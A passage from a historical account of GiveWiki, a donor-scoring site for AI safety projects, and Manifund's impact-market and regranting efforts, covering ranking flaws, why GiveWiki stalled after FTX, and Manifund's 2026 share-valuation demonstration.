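Other gaps came from how the site displayed projects. When Drescher posted *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* on LessWrong, a reader asked why Lightcone Infrastructure had a support score of 208 but was missing from the front-page table. She replied that the table left out projects without a donation page, and that the team had not found one for Lightcone. The team still controlled Lightcone's entry and offered to hand it over.

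### Whose judgement the December ranking reflected

By 7 December, when Drescher published *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (2023), the site had data on 220 donors and 88 projects. Of these, 92 donors had scores above zero and 33 projects had positive support. The top three projects were FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center. The Simon Institute works on global catastrophic risks through international organizations in Geneva, and the Alignment Research Center studies how to make future AI systems act in line with human interests.

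Only 36 donors had supplied their own records. The team had taken most of the data from public sources, including a collection kept by Vipul Naik and the published grants of several large funders. The full donor ranking was private because donors could choose not to appear. Its top three were Jaan Tallinn (a wealthy individual funder of AI safety work), Open Philanthropy, and the FTX Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund no longer existed, but its old grants still raised the scores of the projects it had chosen.

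This was a serious weakness because the site was supposed to find what large funders had missed, and a donor who followed its top recommendations was largely following those funders. Drescher acknowledged that the three leading projects were mainly ones that professional grantmakers in effective altruism liked. For less orthodox choices, she suggested Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had support scores of 209. Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the influence on the Center on Long-Term Risk's score, Tallinn for 10%, and seven other donors for the rest.

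A LessWrong reader noticed that the top 22 projects all scored between 186 and 213, with a steep drop below them, and asked whether one donor had backed all 22 and none of the others. Drescher, who had looked at the projects on either side of the drop, attributed it to a safeguard. If a single donor had more than 90% of the influence on a project's score, the site ignored that donor until others had registered their gifts. She took such cases as a sign of missing data and did not want one donor to have so much power.

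The safeguard itself distorted the rankings. Suppose a highly ranked donor accounts for 92% of a project's support and a few small donors for 8%. The site discards the 92%, and the project drops to the bottom of the list. If another small gift lowers the large donor's share to 89%, nearly all the support returns. A project could rise or fall by dozens of places depending on whether one more supporter had filled in a form. The rule also worked against the kind of discovery the site most wanted to reward, in which a knowledgeable donor is the first to back an unknown project.

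Drescher found it plausible that so many projects scored almost the same, because AI safety is too uncertain for anyone to be confident that one project is much better than another. But her evaluators had seen large differences between projects, and a donor choosing among 22 projects with nearly equal scores would have learned little from the ranking.

An AI safety researcher had already raised a deeper objection on LessWrong that autumn, arguing that nobody could reliably tell, even years later, which technical research had brought a solution closer. A scoring system would therefore end up "measuring our guesses against our guesses". If it grew, it would draw researchers towards work with quick, visible results and away from less obvious ideas that might matter more. The researcher was less worried about scoring campaigns for a moratorium, whose effects are easier to understand, and expected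 the system to do some good while it stayed small.

Drescher replied that she was probably even more pessimistic about measuring impact, but she did not think a few hundred dollars would change anyone's research. The people she knew were living on savings, small grants and help from friends, and a little extra money might keep them in the field for another three months. She accepted that the incentives would need more care if the site grew a thousandfold.

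## Why the work stopped in 2024 and what followed

The project's last post on the EA Forum was the ranking Drescher published on 7 December 2023. The next post listed on her profile, from 9 August 2025, is about another subject, and she posted no closing notice in between.

The best account of the ending is a comment she left beneath another user's list of charities that deserved more money. She wrote that the team had started GiveWiki in January "of last year", so the comment dates from 2024. She said that she and her cofounder would keep the site running, but that during 2023 they had great difficulty finding donors or grantmakers who wanted to use it. They would probably have to wait for the next "funding overhang", a time when funders have more money than they can easily find uses for.

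Development of GiveWiki seems to have stopped gradually, without a formal end, and neither the site nor the company has a known closing date. A copy of the front page that a third party stored in December 2025 still invites founders to publish projects and offers scouts influence over $700,000 a year. That was the total in November 2023, so the team had probably not updated the page since about then. The copy doesn't prove that the site was still online. It gives the company's name as Good Exchange, PBC, apparently GoodX's full name, and has no notice that the company had closed. By 2026, Drescher's profile said she had "previously" launched the charity evaluator.

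### Why so few people used the site

Drescher's comment gives several reasons for the shortage of users, beginning with the collapse of FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them because it had passed billions of dollars to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to grants, and its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of them.

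According to Drescher, most of the grantmakers the team was in touch with lost their funding that month. This fits what had happened to the two funders interested in certificates. But the collapse came two months before the team began GiveWiki, so it can't have been what went wrong during 2023. The team had chosen to build a tool for grantmakers just after many ran out of money. Some money for small AI safety grants also remained. Manifund, the other platform for retroactive funding, ran a $1.5 million AI safety programme in 2023.

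Other grantmakers wanted to wait until GiveWiki was mature, but its rankings could only improve if knowledgeable people registered their donations. Those people had little reason to register until other donors followed their lead. The play money might have given them another reason to take part, but it also had to wait until the site had more users.

The team tried to get around this by importing public grant records, but that filled the ranking with the choices of large funders, which grantmakers could already look up. About 50 donors had registered interest by October 2023, which seems to contradict Drescher's later statement that hardly anyone wanted to use the site. Most of the 50 were probably willing to fill in a form but not to change how they gave, since only 36 donors had supplied their own records by December.

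A donor could have broken the circle by promising money, for example $100,000, to whichever projects the best scouts chose. Scouts would then have had a reason to take part while the rankings were still poor. Greg Colbourn's $50,000 partly served this purpose, but only for projects seeking a moratorium.

Drescher's remaining reason was that many smaller donors "had no trouble finding great funding gaps without our help". This is her most damaging explanation, because it suggests that the site's intended users didn't need it. In 2023 she had argued that projects couldn't raise even $2,000 because donors couldn't find and assess them. But when money is scarce, even well-known good projects go unfunded, and a donor with a few thousand dollars can simply pick one. Drescher's comment includes a small example of finding a project without the site. She thanked the person who had written the list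 off the cuff for drawing her attention to a project that promoted Chinese tofu.

Donors who are content with their choices may still be missing better ones. GiveWiki never tested whether its recommendations were better than what people found by themselves, but it had to persuade busy people that the difference was worth their time. One reader of Drescher's comment thought GiveWiki looked like just a list of charities and asked what else it did.

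GoodX was also short of money. Drescher wrote that the team couldn't yet afford to start registering its impact credits and couldn't pitch a site based on scores to profit-seeking investors. Since GiveWiki didn't handle donations itself, it had no obvious source of income while it waited for users.

### Manifund's parallel attempt

Austin Chen, one of the buyers in the team's 2022 contest, helped build Manifund with much the same aim. *What happened to impact markets?* (Chen, 2026) recounts its history. Manifund began as a way for traders on Manifold, Chen's prediction market, to give their winnings to charity. The FTX Future Fund approved a $500,000 grant for this in about April 2022. Scott Alexander, who had already run one round of ordinary grants, then wanted to try an impact market, and Chen and Rachel Weinberg built a site for it in less than two weeks.

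They chose forecasting projects because Alexander, and perhaps Manifold, could judge the results and act as retroactive funders. The round therefore had a buyer from the start, which GoodX never secured for its investors. *Manifund*, an index of Alexander's posts, dates the first to 24 February 2023.

Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes an auction in which a founder sets a minimum funding goal and accredited investors bid until a fixed date. If the bids reach the goal, the founder receives the money and the investors who put the highest value on the project receive shares; otherwise, the project gets nothing. Alexander had recommended this protection against half-funded projects in 2022. Limiting the auction to accredited investors dealt with one of the legal problems that had deterred GoodX.

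The market worked, but it was slow and required a lot of paperwork. After the first sale, Manifund had nothing to do for six months while the founders carried out their projects. For a later round, about 140 of Alexander's grant applicants qualified and expressed interest, but only 44 had signed the documents and appeared on the site when he reported on the round. A forum user who liked certificates argued that because they are less convenient than grants, they mostly attract projects that have failed to get a grant, so investors choose from a weaker pool.

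During the six-month wait, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that Manifund take up regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to knowledgeable individuals who decide which projects to fund. In mid-2023 he introduced the team to a willing donor, and regranting became a large part of Manifund's work.

Regranting used the same scattered knowledge that GiveWiki hoped to collect, but regrantors already had money to spend, so they didn't have to build up a score before having any influence. Manifund also earned about $75,000 in commission for running the 2023 programme. This gave it an income while its market was idle, though Chen was warning of a funding shortfall soon afterwards.

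According to *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund has run the AI safety programme every year since 2023. The announcement's leading example is a $143,000 grant that four people made in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organization. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund chose this success for an appeal for funds, so it is weak evidence about the average grant, but it illustrates the kind of early discovery that both projects wanted to encourage. In an impact market, the four could have sold their stake to Coefficient Giving and spent the proceeds on another unknown project.

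Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, acknowledge that the approach of the Future Fund, Manifund's first funder, inspired much of Manifund's current work. Chen adds that the collapse of FTX harmed its users, including him. Ellison, who had run Alameda and gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud, took a full-time job at Manifund in August 2026. Her work includes research on how to direct charitable money.

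In 2026, Chen concluded that the plan to prove impact markets through small tests had failed. At that scale, he wrote, "the whole endeavor isn't really worth the complication". Few people have both the judgement of a good angel investor and the time to apply it to small charities, and coordinating everyone is expensive. Nobody signed up for a session he proposed on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander.

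He thought founders could get many of the same benefits by setting up ordinary companies or public benefit corporations. Charitable funders could then buy shares at the start, and a large foundation could later pay the company a prize or invest at a higher valuation. Company law already settles who owns what. GoodX was a public benefit corporation, but that would have helped only if funders had wanted to buy its shares or services. The proposal also doesn't work for the many AI safety organizations that are already nonprofits, because they have no shares to sell.

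A critic argued in a reply to Chen on LessWrong that most of the work an impact market rewarded would have happened anyway, and that an uncertain payment gives people little incentive. GoodX's forum contest supports the first point, since 17 of its 20 entries already existed. The critic suggested limiting a market to a group such as the graduates of one fellowship. Chen found this reasonable but noted that a market narrowed far enough becomes a prize. He hoped there would eventually be one system that covered every cause.

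### Valuing charities by what they raise later

Chen now wanted to demonstrate the idea with imaginary trades first. In 2026 Manifund launched impact-exchange.org, which shows what shares in five AI safety organizations might have been worth if people had been trading them all along. The five are Timaeus, Lightcone Infrastructure, the research training programme MATS, the journalism organization Tarbell, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

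Manifund grouped each organization's public donation records by year. It assumed that the organization had started with a million shares and sold new ones each year, with the new shares making up a fifth of the total after the first year's sale, a sixth after the second, a seventh after the third, and so on. Each year's donors split the new shares in proportion to their gifts. If donors paid $1 million for a fifth of an organization, this method valued the whole organization at $5 million.

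In Manifund's invented example, Aria gives $200,000 and Ben gives $800,000 in the first year, and Charlie gives $1.5 million in the second:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| New shares | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Portion of the organization sold | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Price per share | $4 | $6 |
| Value of the organization | $5 million | $9 million |
| Value of Aria's 50,000 shares | $200,000 | $300,000 |

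Under this schedule, the organization issues 250,000 new shares a year, however much it raises. The price of a share is therefore the year's donations divided by 250,000, and the value of an early donor's shares grows as fast as the organization's annual fundraising. If donations stay at $1 million a year, Aria gains nothing, although the organization's total value rises from $5 million to $15 million over ten years. A charity that finishes its work and needs less money appears to lose value.

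GiveWiki had a separate check on donors because their scores depended on ratings by evaluators, who tried to judge what each project had achieved. The evaluators were few and often disagreed. On Manifund's site, by contrast, a donor does well if other donors later give more. The top names are still similar. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn lead Manifund's ranking, and both were in GiveWiki's top three, Coefficient Giving under its old name.

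Forum readers quickly objected that the site measures fundraising rather than impact. One pointed out that later investors also set a start-up's price, but its sales eventually show whether they guessed right, which never happens with a charity. Someone who gives $1 million to a malaria charity instead of an animal charity may simply care more about people, so the gift reveals little about which charity is better run.

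Manifund replied that later donations are still a useful signal, because large funders assess a project's impact before deciding how much to give. It also expected opinions about past work to converge as the work's effects became clearer, and suggested adding rough cost-effectiveness estimates. The reply is reasonable as long as the large funders judge projects independently, but there are so few of them that one foundation's change of mind can look like a change in a charity's worth. Lightcone's value on the site has fallen over the past few years because Coefficient Giving withdrew its support. If funders began to consult the prices, the signal would weaken further.

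Another reader asked why an altruist would buy out an earlier donor when the same money could go straight to the project. Manifund answers that the purchase returns money to someone who has shown good judgement and can spend it on the next project. In its proposed market, traders could use their profits only for more donations, which would also remove most of the incentive to gamble on harmful projects. The demonstration avoids GiveWiki's circle for now because it needs only public records and no users, but a real market would need charities and donors willing to trade.

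### The new AI money

Chen thought the time was right to try again because AI companies were making many of their employees and investors rich. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described the expected windfall in August, while the effective altruism movement was still recovering from FTX's collapse. After Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, went public that autumn, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company had pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders had pledged 80% of theirs.

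This resembles the funding overhang Drescher had been waiting for. Her condition also required that grantmakers have trouble finding good projects. One reader who criticized Manifund's demonstration expected they would, with money growing much faster than the number of people able to assess applications.

It would also leave the field dependent on one industry again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted put the chance at 10% or more. Chen suspects that large funders such as Tallinn are heavily exposed.

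Other people had already started on parts of GiveWiki's plan. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, lets funders rely on evaluators with strong track records and share the cost of a project. It has completed its first round of grants. In mid-2026 Matt Brooks, probably the same person who had worked with Drescher and Christie, helped organize a $1 million grant round for AI safety. His team wanted to build a public catalogue of projects with endorsements and each team's track record. Unlike GiveWiki, both efforts had money to distribute from the first round.

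Drescher had meanwhile worked on an AI mental health service. By 2026 she was looking for grantmaking jobs in AI safety and related fields, and she again proposed retroactive funding, alongside research grants and help for new organizations. In forum comments she estimated that funders could increase their grantmaking capacity at least a hundredfold, with a factor of 10 from hiring obvious candidates and another factor of 10 to 100 from paying for results.

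The second range matches the gain she had claimed for impact markets in 2022, but she was now applying it to assessing grants. That makes the argument stronger, because saving staff time matters most when funders have more money than time to assess proposals. She gave no evidence for the size of the saving. She also thought the fund for rewarding results had to be much larger than anything her team had offered. She suggested that $10 million, about a thousand times the budget of the 2022 forum contest, might be enough to start, and that $1 billion could be the goal.
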